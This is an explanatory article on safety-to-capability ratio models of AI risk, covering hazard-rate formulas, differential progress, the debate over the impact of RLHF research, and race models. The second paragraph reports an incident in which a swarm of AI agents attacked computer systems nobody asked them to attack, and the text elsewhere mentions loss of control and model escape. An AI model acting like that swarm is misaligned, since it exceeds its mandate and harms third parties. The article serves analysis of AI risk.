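# Safety-to-Capability Ratio Models of AI Risk

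## What a safety-to-capability ratio model claims

A safety-to-capability ratio model describes the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing safety knowledge, written S, with capability, written C. Capability is what AI systems can do, from writing software to planning a cyberattack. Safety knowledge is the accumulated stock of methods that make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning something humanity could not undo, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems. These methods include ways to train a system towards the goals its developers intend, to look inside it, and to test it before release. In the model, risk depends on S relative to C because methods good enough for a weak system may fail on a strong one.

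Most people know the idea as the demand that safety keep pace with capability. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that capability might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capability so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". He cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried about a later swarm that was just as misaligned and more capable. In the model's terms, the danger grows when capability (C) rises and safety (S) stays the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older principle of differential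 technological development, which favours speeding up protective technologies over dangerous ones, rests on a similar comparison.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects outright the rival view that the odds of disaster are fixed. A ratio model is one way to make that dependence precise.

### The ratio, the gap and the fixed requirement

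The simplest formal version is

risk = f(S/C), where f falls as S/C rises.

Nothing else about S or C enters. Double both and the risk stays where it was.

Suppose S and C both start at 100, S grows 20 percent a year and C grows 50 percent. After one year they are 120 and 150, and the ratio has dropped from 1 to 0.8. After two years they are 144 and 225, and the ratio is 0.64. The ratio falls by a fifth every year, however large S becomes. After ten years safety knowledge has grown sixfold, capability has grown 58-fold, and the ratio is about 0.11. In the model, risk rises every year of that decade even though safety knowledge keeps growing.

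The difference in growth rates therefore determines whether risk rises or falls. A safety breakthrough that doubled S overnight would return the ratio to its level of about three years earlier, but the decline would then resume at the same rate. Cutting capability growth to 20 percent would stop the decline but would not restore the ratio to an earlier level.

In a gap model, risk depends on the difference between capability (C) and safety (S). If both are measured in logarithms, this is equivalent to a ratio model, because ln C − ln S = ln(C/S). *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), uses a gap model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate. Disaster becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and its probability never falls as the gap widens. If the paper's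 two scales are read as logarithms, this is a ratio model in which risk vanishes once S/C reaches one.

The model changes if we read the same scales as plain amounts. If S is 10 and C is 20, and both grow by half, to 15 and 30, the ratio stays at one half but the gap widens from 10 to 15. To keep the gap from widening, safety has to add as many units as capability does, not just grow by the same percentage.

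Under a fixed requirement, by contrast, some finite amount of safety knowledge is enough, however much capability grows afterwards. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, calls such problems "once-and-done" and gives the example of fire-resistant building material, which still works in much larger buildings. In "ongoing" problems such as computer security, each advance in the underlying technology opens new routes of attack. He suspects that mixtures of the two are common. With a fixed requirement, the growth rates above lead to the opposite conclusion. At 20 percent a year, S reaches a hundred times its starting size in about 25 years, and if that is enough, the problem stays solved, provided that no catastrophe came first.

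The slogan fits either model. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That time might bring safety research closer to completion, or it might improve a ratio that somebody will have to maintain indefinitely. The policy for the first two years could be the same in both cases, but what happens in the third year would have to differ.

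### Risk settled once and risk that accumulates

A formula for risk also has to specify when the danger strikes, which could be at a single moment. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain, 2015) assumes that a certain amount of research suffices to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work a human can, and that another amount suffices to build a friendly one. Whichever total the world reaches first decides the outcome. That model combines a fixed requirement with one-time risk, but a ratio model can have one-time risk too. Only the ratio on the day C crosses the dangerous level then matters, and a low ratio the year before does no harm. A commenter on the essay called the assumption of one-time risk its most controversial, because it supposes that the first AGI immediately brings either ruin or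 utopia. If people instead have a long time to work on the system as it develops, the model is of little use.

The alternative is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year. Then H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the later months only count if the earlier ones passed safely.

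If the hazard depends on S/C and safety grows as fast as capability, the hazard stays constant, but the cumulative probability of catastrophe keeps rising. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, that probability reaches 70 percent after ten years and tends towards certainty.

An improving ratio may not be enough either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard over all future time, H, is finite. In one of their illustrations, the hazard is the technology level multiplied by an index that shrinks as (1+t)^−2, which represents policies and tools that promote safety ever more effectively. In ratio terms, C is technology, S is (1+t)^2, and the hazard is C/S. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1+t)^1.5, S/C still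 rises for ever and the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly for H to be finite, so catastrophe is certain. The functional forms are illustrative, so the 14 percent is not an estimate of the real chance of survival. But if the ratio sets a hazard rate, safety has to outgrow capability by enough to keep H finite.

Hazard can come from being somewhere or from getting there. State hazard accrues for each month spent at a given capability level. A family living on a flood plain faces this kind of danger, since every further year adds another chance of a flood. Step hazard accrues for each unit of capability gained, however fast the gain comes. A hiker whose route crosses six rivers faces six chances of drowning, whether the trip takes a week or a month. For AI, Gan locates state hazard in the operation of an existing model, which has more chances to act against its developers' intentions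 the longer it is in use. Step hazard lies in training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. He credits the distinction to Bostrom and writes the hazard rate as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S).

Here F is the capability of the most advanced model, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of advance, dF/dt, gives the step hazard per month. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion. (Gan's S is already a logarithm, so adding ln 2, about 0.69, halves the hazard.) Going slower adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard of a given increase in capability unchanged unless safety improves in the meantime, so it is not obvious how speed affects the total. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*,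 Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technology growth is typically above zero.

### Three things called "the ratio"

"The ratio of safety to capability" can mean a ratio of stocks of knowledge, of rates of progress, or of shares of spending and staff. The models above concern stocks of knowledge. People often switch between these meanings partway through an argument, and their conclusions then do not follow.

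Safety can advance faster than capability (a comparison of rates) while still lagging behind it (a comparison of stocks). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if everyone pauses when the leading firm is a distance D above the safety threshold, capability stops advancing while safety continues at its usual speed g. The hazard continues until the threshold catches up, after a time D/g, because existing systems are still ahead of what people know how to make safe.

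Shares of spending are the easiest of the three to count but the furthest from what the models describe. A share covers this year's effort, while a stock is the total from all years so far. Suppose a field has 1,000 units of capability knowledge and 100 of safety knowledge, then starts to split its effort evenly and adds 100 units of each. Safety now gets half of the effort, but the ratio of stocks has risen only from 0.10 to 0.18.

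Extra safety spending may also bring diminishing returns. In Gan's numerical scenario, a lab that moves all its computing power into safety research raises the safety share twentyfold, from 5 to 100 percent, but learns about safety only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab learns something just by studying its deployed models, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. The multiplier is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × √20. He chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them. In any version with diminishing returns, learning would still grow more slowly than the safety share, though the gap might be smaller.

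Productivity can also drift while budget shares stay fixed, so an audit of the shares alone would miss the change. At full speed, the same hypothetical lab keeps half its computing power in capability research and 5 percent in safety research for 18 months. Over that time, its capability research becomes 28 times as fast, because computing power grows and the lab's own models speed up the work. Its safety research continues to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard each month.

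### The problem of units

S and C have no natural common unit. Gooen and Shovelain say their units of research are "not precisely defined but are directly comparable", but that comparability is a large assumption. Without some convention for measuring both, a statement such as "S/C is 0.8" has no meaning.

The growth rate of safety knowledge, S, depends on the scale used to measure it. A switch from metres to feet leaves a percentage unchanged, but scales for S can differ by more than their units. Suppose one researcher's index of S grows 20 percent a year, and another researcher prefers the cube of that index, which ranks every state of knowledge in the same order but grows 73 percent a year. If capability, C, grows 50 percent a year, the ratio of S to C falls by 20 percent a year on the first index and rises by 15 percent on the second, though the facts are the same. So a ratio model's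 defining assumption, that equal percentage growth in S and C leaves risk unchanged, is partly an assumption about which scales to use. Only evidence that ties both scales to the chance of catastrophe could justify it, and until someone has that evidence, the claim that safety is growing more slowly than capability is neither true nor false.

Cotton-Barratt proposes measuring safety and capability by inputs, the dollars or researcher-months that a given level of either would be expected to take. This provides a common unit but no reason to think that one ratio of inputs is equally safe at every level of capability. Cotton-Barratt himself treats the required safety spending as a function that may rise and fall as capability increases.

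Gan measures capability by the hazard it would create with no protection, and safety by the factor that divides this hazard, so the hazard rate is the ratio of the two by definition. This is the cleanest choice of units in theory, but, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this directly for an event that has never happened.

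A third option is to express safety in terms of capability. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) defines safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, so S becomes roughly the highest level of C that people can handle. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold works in the same way. An advantage of this approach is that parity has a plain meaning. But people can locate the threshold only if they can already judge which systems are safe, which is most of the problem.

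All these proposals reduce safety and capability to a single number each. Carlsmith acknowledges that capability and the range of capability people can handle safely both have many dimensions, and Cotton-Barratt has the same reservation. A developer might guard well against terrorists misusing its model but badly against the model escaping, and an average of the two would hide that weakness.

Safety and capability also can't always be separated. *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes what an AI system can do from people's ability to get what they want by using it. In the second sense, a safer system is a more capable one, since its users presumably do not want a catastrophe, so safety work raises both S and C. Ratio models need the first sense. Even then, a technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably may also let it finish longer tasks, and someone has to decide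 how much of the gain to count under S and how much under C.

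## Differential progress arguments and the harm done by capabilities research

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom offered the strategy as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Technology can raise or lower the risk of extinction, so he wanted to treat each technology according to its effect. The broader term differential progress also covers advances that are not technologies in the usual sense, such as philosophical insights and better political institutions.

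Steering technology can be worthwhile even if people will eventually build anything feasible, because the order in which inventions arrive matters. A country that has a vaccine a year before a pathogen escapes is much better off than one that gets it a year later, even if both end up with the same inventions. According to *Differential technological development*, an introduction compiled from existing writings, Bostrom rejects the common argument that eventual development makes steering futile. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, point to low-emission technologies as a case where societies have already favoured the safer option. They conclude that this approach can sometimes work even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

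Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the part of safety work that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend), argued more broadly in 2014 that what matters in the long run is how fast people create problems compared with how fast they solve them. This is in effect a ratio model, though he didn't express it as a formula. He agreed that faster progress improves life for the people who live through it. But most dangers that could permanently change humanity's future come from technology, so faster progress brings them forward at almost the same rate as the means of coping with them. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, Christiano argued, the nineteenth century would have been more pleasant, and later events would have happened a hundred years earlier. He considered differential progress about ten times as important as progress in general.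 He allowed for dangers whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroids, but put the risk from them at less than 0.01 percent a year.

His conclusion assumes that a general speed-up helps safety about as much as it helps capability, which others doubted.

### The serial-work argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against that assumption in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He compares worlds whose economies grow at 1 percent and 4 percent a year, and guesses that the slower world has better odds of a safe outcome. He thinks safety work consists largely of insights that build on one another, so people have to do it in series, while developers can build an unsafe AI from pieces that separate teams work on in parallel. He also thinks unsafe AI development gains more from computing power.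 A richer world can hire more people and buy more computers, which would therefore speed up unsafe AI more than safety work. Yudkowsky did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, because he expected any attempt to have a tiny effect.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work* accepts his other assumptions but reaches the opposite conclusion. If growth makes each person more productive, one researcher can do in a career what would otherwise have taken several people, and nobody has to take over halfway and learn the problem from scratch. Growth would then make research more serial. Self-driving cars, for instance, would free the hours researchers now spend in traffic. This is a fair point about working hours, but it helps less if the bottleneck is how long a person needs to think through a hard problem.

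Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the serial-work argument to individual research projects in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering researchers who say their work does good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances capability. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, and adding researchers doesn't shorten a strand. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 parallel years but brings AGI two years closer. That leaves 24 years for strands that take 25, so the alignment work isn't finished before AGI arrives.

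The toy model has only one year of slack, so losing two leads to failure. If AGI were 40 years away, the same trade would be well worth making. The model does show that a surplus of one kind of safety work can't make up for a shortage of another. Whether a shortage exists is a matter of judgement, and Soares bases his on the history of science. He thinks that a theory like general relativity needs somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, and that some fields had to wait for a new generation to abandon a bad framing. He classes studies of how current systems behave as mostly parallel and conceptual work as mostly serial.

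Readers of the note raised two objections. One reader said that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering parallelises well, as the speed of wartime technology shows. The answer was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader thought the argument works only if success requires a comprehensive theory. A "craft" of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help extend it to the generation after. On that view, safety has to stay ahead of capability at each step, but no 25-year strand of research has to finish first.

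Capability research might also include serial work. If it does, a project that adds only parallel capability work doesn't bring AGI closer, so safety researchers lose no time. The reader who raised this point suspected that Soares sees few serial steps left in capability research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives some reason to expect a limit on parallel work there. It argues that technological progress depends on the scarcer of two things, research inputs and the means of dividing up work and combining the results. Teams of AI agents are one such means, and their improvement could relax the limit for both safety and capability research, but Yudkowsky's asymmetry would remain if conceptual work gained less.

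### Two break-even tests

Many projects advance both safety and capabilities, and some algebra shows when such a project lowers risk. The derivation and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the works discussed here.

Suppose a project adds s to safety knowledge S and c to capability C. If risk follows the current ratio, the project helps when

(S + s)/(C + c) > S/C, which simplifies to s/c > S/C.

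Call this the ratio test. The project's safety gain per unit of capability gain has to exceed the ratio that the world already has.

Suppose instead that risk depends only on how much safety knowledge exists on the day C reaches a fixed dangerous level. The project's capability gain then does harm only by bringing that day forward. If the rest of the field adds G<sub>S</sub> to safety and G<sub>C</sub> to capability each year, the project removes c/G<sub>C</sub> years. In that time others would have added G<sub>S</sub> × c/G<sub>C</sub> to S. The project helps when s is larger than this loss, or

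s/c > G<sub>S</sub>/G<sub>C</sub>.

Call this the deadline test. Its benchmark is the yearly safety gain divided by the yearly capability gain.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose S is 50 and grows by 20 a year, while C is 1,000 and grows by 1,000 a year. A project adds 1 to S and 30 to C, and C becomes dangerous at 10,000.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
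| S/C today | 50/1,000 = 0.0500 | 51/1,030 = 0.0495 |
| Years until C reaches 10,000 | 9.00 | 8.97 |
| S on that day | 230.0 | 230.4 |

The project fails the ratio test because it lowers the ratio of safety to capability (S/C). It passes the deadline test because it contributes 1 to safety, more than the 0.6 lost by shortening the time available by 0.03 years. The project's ratio is 1/30, or about 0.033, which is below the ratio test's benchmark of 0.05 but above the deadline test's benchmark of 0.02. In general, the ratio test is stricter when S/C is falling, and the deadline test is stricter when S/C is rising.

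If the ratio sets a hazard rate, the timing of the effect also matters. In the example, the project makes the ratio worse for the first 15 months and better after that, because by then the ratio without the project has dropped below 1/30. Whether the project raises or lowers the total hazard depends on how steeply the hazard climbs as the ratio falls. The later improvement depends on the assumption that S and C grow by fixed amounts. If both compound, so that the project's 2 percent addition to S and 3 percent addition to C persist, the ratio stays about 1 percent lower at every later date, though the project would still pass the deadline test.

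The deadline test is practical because it needs no common unit for safety and capability. Rearranged, the test is whether s/G<sub>S</sub> exceeds c/G<sub>C</sub>, and both of these are lengths of time. The project in the example is worth 0.05 years of normal safety progress, about 18 days, and 0.03 years of normal capability progress, about 11 days. People can debate these figures in days without first agreeing on a unit of safety. Soares's objection still applies, however, because 18 days' worth of parallel work may not replace 11 days of serial work.

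One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that an innovation that sped up safety twice as much as AI would probably still be a bad idea, unless safety work required it. Neither test supports this. Such an innovation passes the ratio test if "twice as much" means twice the percentage gain, and the deadline test if it means twice the time saved, so the claim depends on something like Soares's bottleneck. The same commenter added that the safety field was so small that a little extra money or talent for it should matter more than a large change in the rest of AI. The tests support this claim, because both benchmarks are low when S and its yearly growth are small compared with those of C.

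### The dispute over human-feedback research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that began partly as alignment research and was later used in commercial products. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

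He argued that the work was beneficial because a field has to try basic solutions before it can make progress on harder problems. It is hard to persuade anyone to work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use the same technical components as RLHF. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment progress, and he wanted researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure.

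Christiano made what he called a wild guess that he had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic in the comments thought this was far too low. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, and that its success was mostly due to RLHF.

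The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that and guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The critic believed that this money was spent more directly on AGI than most AI investment, and so shortened timelines three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

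The estimates of lost time range from a few days to about ten weeks. They are all guesses, but they are in the unit that the deadline test uses. The question is whether RLHF research taught people more about safety than the rest of the field would have learned in that time.

The answer also depends on which weeks the world loses. If researchers learn mainly from current models, an early capability advance skips some weeks with weak models, and the weeks with strong models still come. Christiano reasoned similarly when he wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening per week in 2018. But the safety field may instead grow over time, as more people join and slow ideas mature. The world then loses the last weeks before the dangerous level, when the field is at its largest. If the field in the earlier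 example were adding 60 a year by that point, instead of 20, losing 0.03 years would subtract 1.8, and the same project would do harm.

The parties also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to the conversational format, the ease of access, and the public's ignorance of how good language models already were. He thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The best evidence came from two models that OpenAI had trained differently. It trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against predicted ratings. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, though OpenAI might have changed the training data as well. The critic later cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as an example of what happens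 without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. But the critic was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

### Replaceability

Part of Christiano's defence is about replaceability, or how much a researcher adds if others would soon have made the same advance. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he thinks RLHF would probably have been developed without the safety researchers. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought the team, which specialised in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also had safety motives and might have avoided the work if someone had warned him about its commercial effects. According to the critic, the only other capability-focused lab to set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half after GPT-3 was Anthropic, which many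 of the same people had founded.

Another commenter argued from replaceability that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Neither conclusion follows. Christiano answered the first by saying that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. If nobody else would have developed RLHF, the work did some harm, but one still has to weigh that against the benefit.

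Replaceability shrinks both s and c in the break-even tests. If it shrinks them by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, so the project matters less but does not change from harmful to helpful. The verdict can change only if others would have replaced one part sooner than the other. The earlier project added 1 to safety and 30 to capability. If commercial teams would soon have found nine-tenths of the capability gain but only half of the safety gain, the project's own contribution is 0.5 and 3, a ratio of about 0.17, and it passes both tests easily. This pattern is likely when the capability part has an obvious market and the safety part does not.

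Soares notes that mainstream advances are less likely to make a large difference, because someone else is more likely to have the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual research is harder to replace, so if it does shorten the path to AGI, it may shorten it a lot. He nevertheless feels better about highly theoretical alignment work, because he considers it more serial and expects the people who do it to be less likely to publish a dangerous advance. He still advises researchers of both kinds to be careful about publishing.

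These quantities are hard to estimate, so a simpler rule is attractive. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and capability. A reader of *A note about differential technological development* who worked for Hendrycks summarised their advice as minimising "capabilities externalities" (capability spillover, in the terms used here). Judging by the balance amounts to the ratio test, but minimising spillover is stricter. In the earlier example, a project that adds 10 to safety and 100 to capability passes the ratio test and is still worth 8 after subtracting the safety lost to the earlier deadline. A project that adds 1 to safety and almost nothing to capability is worth about 1. The balance standard accepts both projects, but a strict limit on spillover would reject the first, even though it is worth more.

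The strict limit on c protects against wishful thinking. Researchers who estimate s and c for their own work have an incentive to overestimate s, and where scores on safety and capability benchmarks rise together, even an honest researcher can easily mistake a gain in one for a gain in the other. Requiring only that c be close to zero leaves less room for these errors. But it would also exclude much of the work on overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors, because such work often makes those systems more useful if it succeeds.

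### When capability is an input to safety

The main objection to these arguments is that safety researchers need capable models. If they learn by experimenting on the strongest systems available, slowing C also slows S. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when people have systems much closer to posing a risk, because such systems can show the failures that researchers want to study. A reader of Soares's note gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. The visual features that a large network learns from photographs mostly make sense to people, while those that a small network learns from handwritten digits make little sense. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that experiments become more relevant as the deadline approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right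 kind of system. Carlsmith's proposal to have AI systems do safety research would make that research depend even more on capable models.

How much this changes depends on where the safety gains come from. In the earlier example, S grows by 20 a year. Suppose 10 of those come from having another year to think and 10 from the new models that arrive during the year. Losing 0.03 years then reduces S by 0.3 instead of 0.6, because the world still passes through every level of capability and people still learn from the models at each one. If all 20 come from new models, the loss is zero. It can't fall below zero, so on this version of the objection faster capability progress is at best harmless.

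Another version of the objection is that safety researchers learn more in a year with a strong model than with a weak one. Suppose they learn 10 units a year while C is below 5,000, and 40 a year from there to the dangerous level of 10,000. If each half takes five years, they learn 250 units. If developers rush through the first half in two years and keep the second at five, researchers learn only 220. Rushing helps only if developers then add the three years they saved to the second half, which raises the total to 340. The objection therefore supports moving quickly only while systems are weak, and slowly once they are strong.

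Soares doubts that a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to pause at the brink will have much time left there. He argues that several groups will make the key discoveries at about the same time, that the field publishes its insights and guards its secrets badly, and that excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to go on. Christiano is more hopeful that faster progress now will be offset by slower progress later. If people hold back now, he expects faster and more abrupt growth later, when they realise what they have been missing. He would rather reach transformative AI when a training run costs $10 billion than $1 billion, because the higher cost leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

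A commenter on Soares's note argued for lengthening the interval between when people understand the basic shape of AGI and when strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. The commenter guessed that each doubling of that interval could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future, and that keeping deployed systems close to the technical frontier might help lengthen it. Two other readers raised doubts, and if either is right, the early speed-up in capability research would have no benefit. One asked why capability research by safety-minded people would lengthen the interval, when it might bring both ends forward equally. The other expected the interval to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

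*“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that "slower" can mean that a technology arrives after some protective development, in smaller steps, or at a later date. The need for capable models is a reason to care about order and gradualness. A later date has the separate benefit of giving safety work already under way more time.

An argument for speed in general has to rest on something outside the relation between S and C, such as other dangers that a safe AI could remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers a rough guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work lowers this figure by about one percentage point. Delay is then worthwhile as long as a year without superintelligence adds less than one point of risk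 from everything else. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 points a year. Engineered pandemics are far more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates their risk at about 1 in 30 for the century, which is about 0.03 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. Engineered pandemics alone would therefore justify hurrying only if a year of alignment work lowered the risk by less than about a thirtieth of what the essay guesses.

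## Race models in which developers trade safety for speed

Race models are meant to explain the yearly growth of safety and capability, which the break-even tests took as given. Each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Since the balance between safety and capability results from competition in these models, a discovery or policy that ought to improve it may fail to do so because developers change their choices in response.

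### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model that many later papers build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

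A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, teams do not care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth about 1 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.005 overall, and the other team has the same incentive to cut safety.

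As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. Teams stop cutting safety at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut of 0.01 are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be with complete safety. For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

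If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to choose a safety level more than Δ below s, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e) × s from losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to undercut. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. In the third case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks.

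Averaged over the capabilities that teams might draw, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

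"Racing to the Precipice" describes the effect of information as surprising. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table, and the paper describes it as close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Information is dangerous because close rivals can learn from it that they are close.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that much of this result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Their model adds luck and varies how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. Publishing capabilities then makes teams that are far apart relax and teams that are close race harder. The second effect outweighs the first only when leads are close to decisive. When luck mattered more, they often found public information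 safer than private information.

In a ratio model, more capability with the same safety means more risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model is not literally a ratio model, because the risk depends only on the winner's safety level, s, and adding the same amount to every team's capability changes nothing. Capability enters through µ, which sets how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. A higher µ makes the race safer because it makes skill differences between teams larger compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. The safety level s also differs from the stock of safety knowledge S, since any team in this model could build a completely safe AI if it accepted the delay.

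### When developers spend a safety gain on performance

If researchers found a cheap way to make AI systems safer and every company learned about it, the systems on the market a few years later could still be just as risky as before, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. The web app implements a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a tool for exploring risky competition. The model centres on a curve that shows the highest performance a company can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can either keep its performance and lower its risk, or build something more capable at the old level of risk. Economists call the second response risk compensation, as when a driver goes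 faster because he is wearing a seatbelt.

A simple example, not taken from these works, shows that the offset can be complete. Suppose a developer chooses performance p, the chance of disaster is p/k, where k measures safety knowledge, and the developer earns p if there is no disaster. The developer maximises its expected payoff, p × (1 − p/k), by choosing p = k/2. With k = 100, it chooses a performance of 50 and accepts a 50 percent risk. If a breakthrough doubles k to 200, it chooses a performance of 100, and the risk is still 50 percent. The risk in this example equals the ratio of capability to safety, but the developer chooses that ratio, so new safety knowledge increases capability without reducing risk.

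The result changes if performance has an upper limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose the limit is 60. Raising k from 100 to 120 still doesn't reduce the risk, because the developer raises performance from 50 to 60. Any further increase in k lowers the risk, which falls to 30 percent at k = 200. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be at the boundary already, so safety research helps most when companies are reckless, and a small improvement may do little when they are holding back out of caution.

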